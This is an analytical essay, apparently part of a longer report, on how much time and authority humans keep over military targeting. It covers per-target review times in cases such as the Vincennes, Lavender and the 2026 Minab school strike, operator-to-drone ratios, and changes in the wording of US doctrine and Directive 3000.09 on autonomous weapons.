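If a proper judgement takes 10 seconds, one operator can handle 38 drones or five of the slower missiles, but not even one of the fastest, which leaves only 7 seconds. Cheap drones are therefore a problem of numbers more than of speed, and more operators can help against them if each has a console and a separate share of the tracks. More operators can't help against the fastest missiles, because each judgement would still take 10 seconds.

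A crew can also judge the six missiles as one group, and the Pentagon's directive lets an operator select a group of targets. This gives the crew the full 52 seconds for the decision, but nobody checks each track separately to see whether it is a returning friendly aircraft.

In air defence, the attacker causes most of the reduction in the time a crew has to veto, so that reduction is weak evidence of what the defending government wants. It is more useful for predicting when a crew will feel that it has to switch to automatic mode.

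### Three minutes and forty seconds on the Vincennes

More time to decide does not always prevent mistaken killings. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Navy's inquiry, the captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, more than four times the 52 seconds in the example above.

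The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily, but crew members told Rogers that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. An operator also reported a military identification signal, which he had probably picked up from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The crew radioed warnings and got no answer. One officer said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged him. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, was also following the aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

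The inquiry suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. Once someone had labelled the track a fighter, the Vincennes crew seems to have used the remaining minutes to look for support for that label. The crew misreported the software's correct data. The human in the loop also failed in 2003, when the Patriot crew believed a wrong label from the software and shot down the British Tornado.

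Time still mattered on the Vincennes, where the captain had only three minutes and forty seconds to decide while also fighting gunboats. With ten more minutes, somebody might have noticed that the aircraft was climbing. But more time protects people only if someone is assigned to look for evidence against the attack and can get it to the person who decides.

### The window that a workload sets

Air-defence crews react to attackers that are already on their way. Staff who plan strikes work through a list, and the average time for each target follows from a division:

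time per target = reviewers × working time ÷ proposed targets

If 20 reviewers work without breaks on 1,000 proposals an hour, and one person handles each proposal, each proposal gets 72 seconds. If an intelligence officer, an imagery analyst, a targeting specialist, a lawyer and a commander all have to look at it, each has about 14 seconds. Even with one reviewer per proposal, spending five minutes on the hardest tenth leaves about 47 seconds for each of the others.

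The two inputs come from claims about the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and suggests targets. In a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in exercises. About 20 people matched the output of a targeting staff that had numbered around 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, and the corps wanted to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) repeats that rate as something Maven makes possible, but in Probasco's account it was a goal, and the decisions included rejecting targets as well as choosing them. The 72 seconds is therefore the time per decision that the goal would imply for a staff of that size, and nobody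 has measured such a review.

An American targeting specialist told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, though he did not say how much of either time he spent on judgement and how much on finding and opening files.

An outsider can't work out review rates like these from the number of strikes without knowing how many people checked the targets and when they started. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, or about 42 an hour. Twenty people working round the clock could have spent about 29 minutes on each target, and staff had approved many of them days earlier.

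### Twenty seconds with Lavender

The best-known report of a very short review comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, software that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he reviewed dozens of targets a day, spending about 20 seconds on each. According to the investigation, officers mostly checked that the target was a man, even though the military had sampled Lavender's results and found them wrong in about 10% of cases.

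The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called the tool a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. It did not say how long an examination takes. Both accounts could be partly right, if the rule existed and officers under pressure ignored it. Outsiders have no logs to check, so they must rely on anonymous witnesses and the military, which is an interested party.

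If the officer's account is accurate, his workload doesn't fully explain why he spent only 20 seconds on each target. At that pace, sixty targets take 20 minutes, while a ten-hour shift with no other duties would have allowed ten minutes for each. He presumably had other duties, but the gap is large enough to suggest that his superiors expected little from the check. The check was also too narrow. Listening for a man's voice on a phone could reveal that a target was a woman, but not that he was a policeman or had the same name as a fighter, and the officers said that Lavender made errors of that kind.

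### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the school and the base, and the school gained its own entrances and a sports field, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026). The American record still listed the site as military.

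Militaries build up a library of targets like this one in peacetime and check it again before a war. Drone Wars UK quotes Bloomberg News, which spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, as finding that matching sites from the library took only days before this war, compared with weeks or months in earlier conflicts, and that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists, such as assessing whether a target fitted the aims of the operation, from hours of staff time to minutes.

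The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) attributes this haste to the collapse of negotiations shortly before the operation and to the size of the planned opening assault. The target itself gave no reason to hurry, since the building had stood in the same place for years.

The number of reviewers had also fallen. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. According to The New Indian Express, the team that did this work at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it looked at the Minab site. If, for example, the team had three 12-hour days to review 1,000 targets, one person could spend about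 two minutes on each, compared with about 22 minutes for a team of ten dividing up the list.

### What investigators blame on AI

The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October 2026, and officials intended to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of the public information comes from anonymous officials. They list over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with faulty intelligence, old imagery and cuts to civilian-protection staff. Specifically, they say some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which is a form of automation bias.

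No public account attributes the strike decision to software. The mistake in the record also predated Maven's role in the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noted the changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official target database. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

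The earliest accounts put less blame on the software. In March, sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who compile target lists, and officials thought it unlikely that an AI system had caused the error. That is compatible with the later findings. People made the error and failed to correct it, and some of their colleagues then trusted the software to catch it.

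It is still unclear whether Maven recommended the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that it did, but other summaries of the same investigation don't include that claim. Reports also differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. The Decoder relays a claim that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. No one has published how long a reviewer spent on the Minab file.

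More time might not have saved the school. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target and stayed highly confident that it was military. Five independent reviewers who each have an even chance of catching an error will all miss it about 3% of the time, but five who rely on the same database entry may do no better than one. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally look at targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but that without comparing new satellite photographs with old ones, they had little reason to doubt this one.

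Other evidence suggests that commanders were warned and chose not to spend time on the warning. Cohen's sources in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* say that senior officers bypassed alerts that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, for "expediency". A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If these accounts are right, part of the reviewers' problem was that an alert did not stop the process.

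The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. What is feasible depends partly on the time available, and no rule sets a minimum time. Just Security argues that target data must at least be reasonably current, and that using years-old data on a fixed building visible in public satellite images is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify. That seems right, since otherwise a headquarters could weaken the duty by giving itself less time.

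Minab does not count as a shift in the sense used here, because people approved the target. An observer who checked only whether a human was in the loop would have seen that several people were.

### What a force does with the time it saves

Faster software can give a crew more time to object. In the air-defence example, cutting the processing time from 10 seconds to 2 would lengthen the window for the 900 m/s missile from 7 seconds to 15.

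The same holds for a list of targets. Suppose that 20 reviewers each spend ten minutes assembling the file on a target and two minutes judging it, so that together they handle 100 targets an hour. New software then cuts the assembly to one minute. If the headquarters still asks for 100 targets an hour, reviewers can spend 11 minutes judging each one. If they keep spending two minutes, they can handle 400. If the headquarters demands 1,000, they have 12 seconds for each. The same software can produce any of these results, depending on how many targets a commander asks for.

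Most official statements emphasise speed and output. Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, said that humans would always make the final decisions but that AI can "turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In the American targeting doctrine of April 2026, AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025) reports that the British Army wants to double its lethality with ASGARD, a targeting network that the army's chief says has cut a process of hours or days to seconds or minutes. Maven can assess the damage after a strike and produce a new list of targets within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A headquarters that receives new targets that quickly will find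 it hard to give the time it saves to the people reviewing them.

There is also a serious case that software could improve the review of targets. Before the Minab strike, reviewers lacked a comparison of images and a search of public sources, and software does both quickly. The same American doctrine says that AI may compare data from several platforms to verify it. According to Zee News, Palantir added a function to Maven after the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, and a person familiar with the matter said it had already found some anomalies. Checking targets this way would be a better use of the time software saves than adding more targets to the list. But if reviewers take the absence of a flag as proof that somebody has checked, they could repeat the mistake that some Centcom staff made.

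More targets mean more mistakes even if reviews do not get worse. Drone Wars UK points out that an error rate of 1% on 1,000 targets a day means ten wrong strikes a day. A force that multiplies its targets by ten has to cut its error rate to a tenth to avoid making more mistakes.

To tell whether a force has used the time saved by software to review each proposal for longer or to process more proposals, an outsider needs the number of proposals and the hours people spent judging them, over matching periods before and after the software arrived. If hours per proposal rise, reviewers have received more time, but if they fall while the number of proposals rises, the force has used the saved time to process more. Averages can hide the most rushed approvals, so the force should also publish the median time between a reviewer opening a file and approving it, and the time below which the fastest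 tenth of approvals fall. The age of the newest image at the moment of approval would show whether anyone used the time to look again. The share of proposals that reviewers reject is as ambiguous as an air-defence crew's override rate.

Militaries publish almost nothing about how long reviewers have to veto a target. They announce how many targets they struck and how much faster the process has become, and both numbers go up whether reviewers have gained or lost time. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. If the report includes the times at which each reviewer opened and approved the target's file, the committee will know how long reviewers had for at least one target.

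## More weapons for each operator

A drone operator who gets more drones has less time to judge each target, just as reviewers do when a headquarters sends them more targets. She also has to reroute drones around obstacles, recover lost radio links and bring aircraft home before their batteries run out, all of which takes time away from judging what a weapon is about to hit. This makes the operator ratio, the number of weapons or vehicles that one person controls or supervises, an attractive warning sign. It is a single number, armed forces like to announce it, and their plans have aimed to raise it for about twenty years.

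### How many machines one person can run

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich gave the standard formula for the upper limit on robots per operator, which they called fan-out. The formula depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns away. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again, including the time to understand what is wrong.

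FO = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can run up to four drones (60/20 + 1), because she can attend to three others while the first flies alone. If better navigation software raises the neglect time to 300 seconds, she can attend to fifteen others, and the limit rises to 16.

At either limit the operator is busy every second, so she has no time to approve engagements. If each of the 16 drones finds one possible target per round and a proper judgement takes 30 seconds, the interaction time rises from 20 seconds to 50, and the limit falls to 300/50 + 1 = 7. The force can then give her fewer drones, bring in more operators, or keep the ratio at 16 and stop requiring approval. She may also approve each target faster than she can properly judge it, which is the hardest outcome to detect because the rule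 requiring approval hasn't changed.

Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. In Olsen and Goodrich's main example, performance is speed towards a goal, so a drone flying efficiently towards the wrong building would score well. They also note that operators who distrust a robot intervene sooner. A trusting operator will therefore seem able to run more drones than a sceptical one with the same equipment, and a force that uses such measurements to decide how many drones each operator runs could mistake automation bias for spare capacity.

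Studies have mostly found that one operator can control only a modest number of robots. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, described how to measure that number. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, adding robots brought little benefit beyond about eight, though they expected the figure to depend heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) puts earlier results at eight to twelve. Olsen and Wood's formula is still in use. *FleetScape* (2026) applied it to inspection drones that each needed attention about every 263 seconds, and on that basis tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

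### When drones have to wait

The formula assumes that a drone gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption. People solve hard problems one at a time, so when two drones need help together, one has to wait. A drone also waits when its operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time (WT) to the denominator:

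FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If a drone can operate for 300 seconds without attention (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time (its interaction time), one operator can control up to 16 drones. If drones also wait an average of 40 seconds for the operator, the limit falls to 6.

In a test of the correction, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The participants had different amounts of software help. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves when they met the rules of engagement, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. Most of the waiting, and 72% of it in the busier sessions, came from problems the operator had not noticed.

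The veto version still lost 36%, for the same reason. When participants had to fire the weapons themselves, some forgot a drone and it kept circling without attacking, but in the veto version a forgotten drone fires. The formula counts both as lost time, so it doesn't separate missed attacks from attacks that nobody checked. Across all versions, participants took an average of about 82 seconds to deal with a drone's problem after turning to it. The more automated versions were quicker, but a 30-second chance to veto could easily pass while the operator was busy with another drone.

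Software can also distract operators from the drones. One version predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes to relieve them. When the mission changed often, participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. The researchers judged that these participants were not effectively controlling even four drones.

The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from them. They also cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. If that holds for drone crews, the simple limit of 16 drones falls to 11 and the limit of four falls to two, without accounting for waiting time.

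### One pilot, four Predators

The US Air Force began testing assigning more aircraft to each pilot because it was short of pilots. By October 2005, it had tried software that let one pilot control up to four Predators, its armed surveillance drones (StrategyPage, 2005). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship* explains that the pilot could attack with one aircraft while the other three circled, and that each aircraft still had its own sensor operator to work the cameras.

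A standard Predator crew is one pilot and one sensor operator, so assigning four aircraft to one pilot only cut the number of people needed from eight to five. The pilot also still handled one attack at a time. Similarly, a general told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at the Air Force's four-aircraft console in Nevada, sensor operators could watch a site by themselves and the pilot would take over for an airstrike.

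*United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) made multi-aircraft control official policy. The Air Force was about 100 pilots short and wanted more than 1,100 crews within three to five years. It expected the new consoles, with related changes in training and organisation, to reduce the operators needed for transit flights to and from the target area by up to 40%, and perhaps to provide extra capacity for "specific benign missions". The near-term saving on transit flights required no change in who decided to fire. Much further ahead, the Air Force expected people to be "on the loop" and a single pilot to command swarms on lethal missions, but it said that political and military leaders first had to resolve the legal and ethical questions about machines making lethal decisions.

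General Atomics, which makes the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, built a system for controlling several aircraft at once, but nobody adopted it, one of the company's directors told Host (2019). In August 2019 the company demonstrated a new one, for transit and routine surveillance. *AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict* (Roza, 2024) reports that a pilot and a sensor operator from Air Force Special Operations Command controlled three Reapers on 6 December 2023. Flying several Reapers with one crew is the second of five phases in the command's plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In later phases, single crews are to control several types of drone, and then formations from mobile or remote sites.

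On the public record, the rise in the planned ratio of aircraft to operators has so far been a false alarm. Long after the 2005 test, no public evidence shows that these projects led American crews to stop approving Predator or Reaper strikes. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, wanted one pilot "on the loop" for flying a whole fleet of small drones, but he still expected a human to decide on airstrikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

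### A hundred robots and one commander

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried much larger numbers. Its OFFSET programme planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots and tested them in mock towns that the Army uses for training. The final trial took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

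The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a model of the town from above. The team had written a mission plan, and the commander started its phases one by one or ordered extra "tactics", such as surveying a particular building. Software could choose the vehicles for each tactic. Oregon State University reports that Adams compared the job to a quarterback picking a play.

The fan-out limit applies when every robot needs separate attention, so an operator can exceed it by giving orders to groups. If one order takes 20 seconds and directs twenty drones, the operator spends an average of one second on each. This is harmless when the drones are surveying rooftops, but in an attack one decision covers twenty weapons, and the operator may not have seen any of their targets.

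The researchers estimated workload mainly from wearable sensors and classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates. At one estimate every five seconds, that is roughly half an hour in 17 hours of work. The result is impressive, but there were only two commanders, and both had helped to build the system. The algorithm for estimating workload came from an earlier experiment in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft. The researchers modelled visual workload rather than measuring it, although these commanders did most of their work by looking. The average also doesn't show whether the overload was scattered or came when the swarm met its opponents.

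The larger problem with using the OFFSET trial as evidence about control over force is that it left out most of the difficulty of identifying a target. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. A robot's camera read the tag, a lookup table identified it, and the match triggered the robot's assigned response. Nobody had to decide whether a man with a spade was burying a mine or digging a ditch. Although the trial is good evidence that one trained person can send 100 robots around a town, it is almost no evidence that the same person could judge what 100 armed robots were about to attack.

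In another DARPA programme, CODE, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, and some trials ran with communications offline, according to *GURU* (2026). When the link is down, operators cannot veto an attack, however many there are, so control depends on what the aircraft are allowed to do until contact returns.

### Wingmen and working swarms

The Air Force's 2009 plan also described a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that would accompany a crewed one and, among other jobs, carry extra weapons for it. The service now calls such aircraft Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave a planning figure of 1,000, two for each of 200 new fighters and 300 F-35s.

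Two drones per pilot is a low ratio compared with OFFSET's hundred per operator, and the formula suggests one reason, which is that a fighter pilot also has to fly an aircraft. If she can give the drones a quarter of her attention, the simple limit falls from 16 drones to four, and the limit that allows for waiting falls from six to one or two. Kendall's figure of two was an assumption for planning and budgets, not a finding about pilots' attention, so the match may be a coincidence. A low ratio also doesn't guarantee careful approval. A pilot under fire may have less time to examine a drone's target than someone at a desk with ten times as many drones.

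In Ukraine, it usually takes more than one person to operate a single small attack drone. The crew may include a pilot, a navigator and someone who prepares the explosives. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had begun using software from a local company, Swarmer, to fly drones in groups, typically of three but sometimes as many as eight. Three people could run a group that would otherwise have needed nine. They chose the area to attack, and the software determined which drone would strike and when.

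That raises the ratio from one drone for every three people to one drone per person. These units would rank far behind the American trials by this ratio, yet their software was timing attacks with live bombs. Terminal guidance, which steers a drone over the last stretch to its target, can also change the operator's role in an attack while the ratio stays at one.

The Pentagon is looking for ways to command many more vehicles at once. In January 2026 it opened a $100 million prize competition for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for groups of uncrewed vehicles. If the software works, operators could spend very little time on each vehicle, and the kinds of orders they are permitted to give will matter more than the number of vehicles. An order to "search the wood" leaves the decision to fire for later, whereas "destroy the vehicles in the wood" may settle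 it before anyone knows what is there. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command will presumably need a rule on which of these orders one person may give to fifty drones.

### Count the people who can approve

Better navigation can greatly raise the ratio without affecting the decision to fire. In the first example, an operator who both steered and approved could handle seven drones. If software does all the steering, she spends only 30 seconds on each approval, and the limit rises to 300/30 + 1 = 11. If each drone also finds a possible target only once an hour, the limit rises to 3,600/30 + 1 = 121. One person could therefore still be in the loop for every engagement with a hundred surveillance drones, but might not manage it with two drones in a crowded battle.

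The usual ratio also includes only the crew. The 2009 plan lists many other people who support a Predator or Reaper, including imagery analysts, linguists, maintainers and a mission intelligence coordinator, a post the Air Force created because crews had so much information to combine. A reservist about to train on the Predator said that it "demands more manning than a manned aircraft per sortie", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Maintainers don't help decide what to hit, but analysts may be the only people who know that the men beside a road are farmers. A force can cut its analysts without changing the ratio. It can also give each crew more drones and add analysts, and approval of strikes might then improve.

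A more informative figure is the number of people able to approve engagements, divided by the number of engagements the force expects at its peak. The peak matters because a staff that looks large enough on average may be too small when many engagements come at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of laboratory robots, estimated that one person looking after ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. It added that these averages put no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Alerts from armed drones are likely to be more bunched, since a group that reaches an enemy column will find many targets at once.

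A hypothetical unit has 48 drones, four operators and two officers who approve strikes. At its busiest, it expects 12 proposed engagements in five minutes.

| | Drones per operator | Approvers per peak engagement | Time for each judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 2/12 | 50 seconds |
| After adding 48 unarmed drones that propose no targets | 24 | 2/12 | 50 seconds |
| After better target-finding software, with the original 48 drones | 12 | 2/48 | 12.5 seconds |

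The operator ratio stays the same in the worrying case, although it doubles in the harmless one. If a proper judgement takes 30 seconds, the two officers can handle 20 proposals in those five minutes. The new software would send them 48, so the other 28 would have to wait, lapse or go ahead without approval.

An officer counts as a full approver only if she has the authority to refuse, a working link and the information to judge the target, and is not also flying an aircraft. An operator who spends 70% of her time steering counts as at most about a third of an approver. The force also has to state how long its peak in proposals lasts, because two people can manage 48 proposals in an hour but not in five minutes.

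Forces may reasonably refuse to publish the expected peak, because an enemy could use it to work out how many decoys would overwhelm the officers. They could still give it to a legislative committee in private. Any force that intends to keep individual approval needs the figure anyway to know how many officers to train.

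## Changes of wording in doctrine and policy

A force that can't train enough officers to approve every engagement may instead relax the rule that requires their approval. Outsiders can study a rule more easily than a crew's habits because manuals, directives and policy papers carry dates and governments publish many of them. A new phrase can also appear years before a new weapon. But a phrase may be an order, a permission, a prediction or only a description, and readers can easily mistake one for another.

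### Five questions about two versions of a text

In an invented example, one edition of an air-defence manual reads: "The battery commander must approve each engagement, except in self-defence." The next edition reads: "Operators should monitor engagements and intervene where necessary. In future, the system may engage some targets without operators." A reader can identify what has changed by asking five questions.

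| Question | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The battery commander | Operators |
| Does the verb bind? | Yes ("must") | Weakly ("should") |
| Which step of the engagement does the rule cover? | Approve | Stop |
| What are the exceptions? | Self-defence | None |
| Is it a present rule or an expectation? | Present rule | First sentence a present rule, second an expectation |

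The most serious change is in the crew's role, from approving attacks to stopping them, which moves the crew from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Removing the self-defence exception makes the rule look stricter, but the exception is unnecessary once attacks no longer need approval. The bland sentence before the closing prediction removes the requirement for approval. The prediction would probably get the headlines, although it changes nothing for the crew on duty.

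The force of a binding verb such as "must" depends on the kind of document it appears in. Congress has to pass a new law to change a statute, while the Pentagon can reissue a directive by itself. Commanders follow American joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances justify a departure, and a memo may not bind anyone. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage, among other things, monitoring the technology in use. KJZZ reports that when a congressional watchdog surveyed officials on ten AI projects, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the finished system. The director of the review explained that the tenets came in a memo, not a department instruction.

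Definitions need the same comparison as rules, because a government can keep a promise word for word and change what the words cover.

### A forecast from 2009

The US Air Force's 2009 flight plan for uncrewed aircraft was an early official text that described people moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop." It predicted that people would increasingly monitor how machines carried out certain decisions, and that advances in AI would let systems make combat decisions within legal and policy limits without necessarily needing human input.

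The Air Force passage was a prediction that required nobody to do anything, although its "will" makes it read like an announcement. The "certain decisions" it mentioned could have been about navigation or about firing. Two years later, a Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems made nearly the opposite prediction, which was no more binding. It stated that for the foreseeable future, people would keep control over which individual targets to attack with lethal force.

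Judging by the public record, anyone who read the 2009 plan as a warning of imminent change would have been wrong about Predator and Reaper strikes for 17 years. The forecast could still come true, because the plan runs to 2047. But a warning that spans 38 years does little to help a legislator decide what to ask about this year.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

American joint targeting doctrine sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the edition approved in April 2026 has a new chapter on the future of targeting. It describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions", and describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely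 autonomous systems".

Both descriptions include a person, but the person's role changes from starting the action to watching it. The significance of this change is unclear because an "action" could be launching a missile or telling a drone to point its camera at a road, which would not affect control over force. The chapter concerns the future, and the verbs "envision" and "may require" create no duty. "Completely autonomous" goes further than monitoring, since a person monitoring an attack can usually still stop it, while a completely autonomous system may have nobody able to do so.

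Elsewhere, the doctrine says that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix warns that automation does not replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area. The text also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide any. In the passages Bloomberg quoted, the doctrine uses "must" for caution and weaker verbs for autonomy. This makes it milder than its most quotable sentence suggests, although a hurried headquarters could easily claim to have exercised caution.

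The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets." This does not contradict the doctrine, because the chapter is about the future and the reply is only about the present. Phalanx and Aegis, which remain in service, can already select and fire at targets in their automatic modes. The department can still defend its statement because their rule-based software is older than the current meaning of "AI". DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, had named the same two systems when she explained that the department had been integrating autonomous weapons for decades.

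A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions "significant" and said they came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. If that is accurate, some of the thinking probably predates the Trump administration, so the new chapter is poor evidence of a sudden change of mind. It more strongly suggests that planners expect the change it describes and that senior officers were willing to approve the text.

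The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, so outsiders depend on the sentences that Bloomberg chose. The previous update dates from September 2024, but the latest public edition is from 2018. Even if the Pentagon released the new text, readers could compare it only with the 2018 edition and could not tell which changes were new in 2026. Past editions have become public, some through freedom of information requests. A request for the 2024 edition would therefore be as useful as one for the 2026 edition.

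### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, made minor changes in 2017 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2012 and 2023 editions are both public, so readers can compare them in full.

| Question | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to act? | Commanders and operators | Commanders and operators |
| Does the verb bind? | Weapons "shall be designed" to allow human judgment | Weapons "will be designed" to allow it |
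| Which step does it cover? | The use of force as a whole | The use of force as a whole |
| Which supervised weapons escape senior review? | Those that defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles or ships | The same, plus those that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Is it a present rule or an expectation? | Present rule | Present rule |

The change from "shall" to "will" follows a drafting convention, as the Pentagon has dropped "shall" from its directives in general. Both words create a duty, so the change does not weaken the requirement. The deletion of "human" before "operator" was not a sign of eroding human control either.

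Most of the added text concerns procedure. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, according to the military news site SOFREP, and gained a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to oversee the process. These additions make it harder for an office to claim it did not know a weapon needed review.

The new exemption received much less attention than the missing adjective. It can cover, for example, a gun on an uncrewed boat that fires at approaching drones unless a distant supervisor objects. Under the 2012 wording, three senior officials had to approve such a weapon before development and again before it was fielded. Under the 2023 wording, it can skip both reviews as long as it fires at objects, which presumably include aircraft with a pilot inside. The change has a practical justification, because nobody on board can work the gun and the boat may be lost within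 seconds. But the new exemption allows the risk of a mistaken shot to save equipment, whereas the original allowed it to save a crew.

Both editions let the deputy defence secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In a long war, when most needs are urgent, this waiver could matter more than any other clause.

On balance, the 2023 revision tightened the procedure, widened the exceptions slightly and left the central standard unchanged. It is hard to know how much the procedure mattered, because outsiders can't tell from the flowchart whether any weapon has been through it. After the revision, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon whether it had assessed any autonomous weapon under the directive, and the department did not say.

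### The update due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive again. The Pentagon seems not to have published an updated text by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 edition remains the latest public version.

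The memorandum requires the update to keep AI systems consistent with a policy of faster adoption, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and to ensure that they respect the chain of command. The word "human" occurs once in the memorandum, in a complaint that competitors use AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". The policy itself requires systems to be "controllable", and defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed.

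An operator on the loop would satisfy that definition, and on a loose reading a team that corrects the software after a mistaken strike would too. Both are much weaker forms of control than human approval. However, the definition was bound to be general because the memorandum covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies, including software unrelated to weapons. Under the memorandum, the defence secretary could still keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the directive or require more. A classified annex, also due within 90 days, may contain further rules, so an outsider who eventually compares the directive's two public editions could still miss part of the policy.

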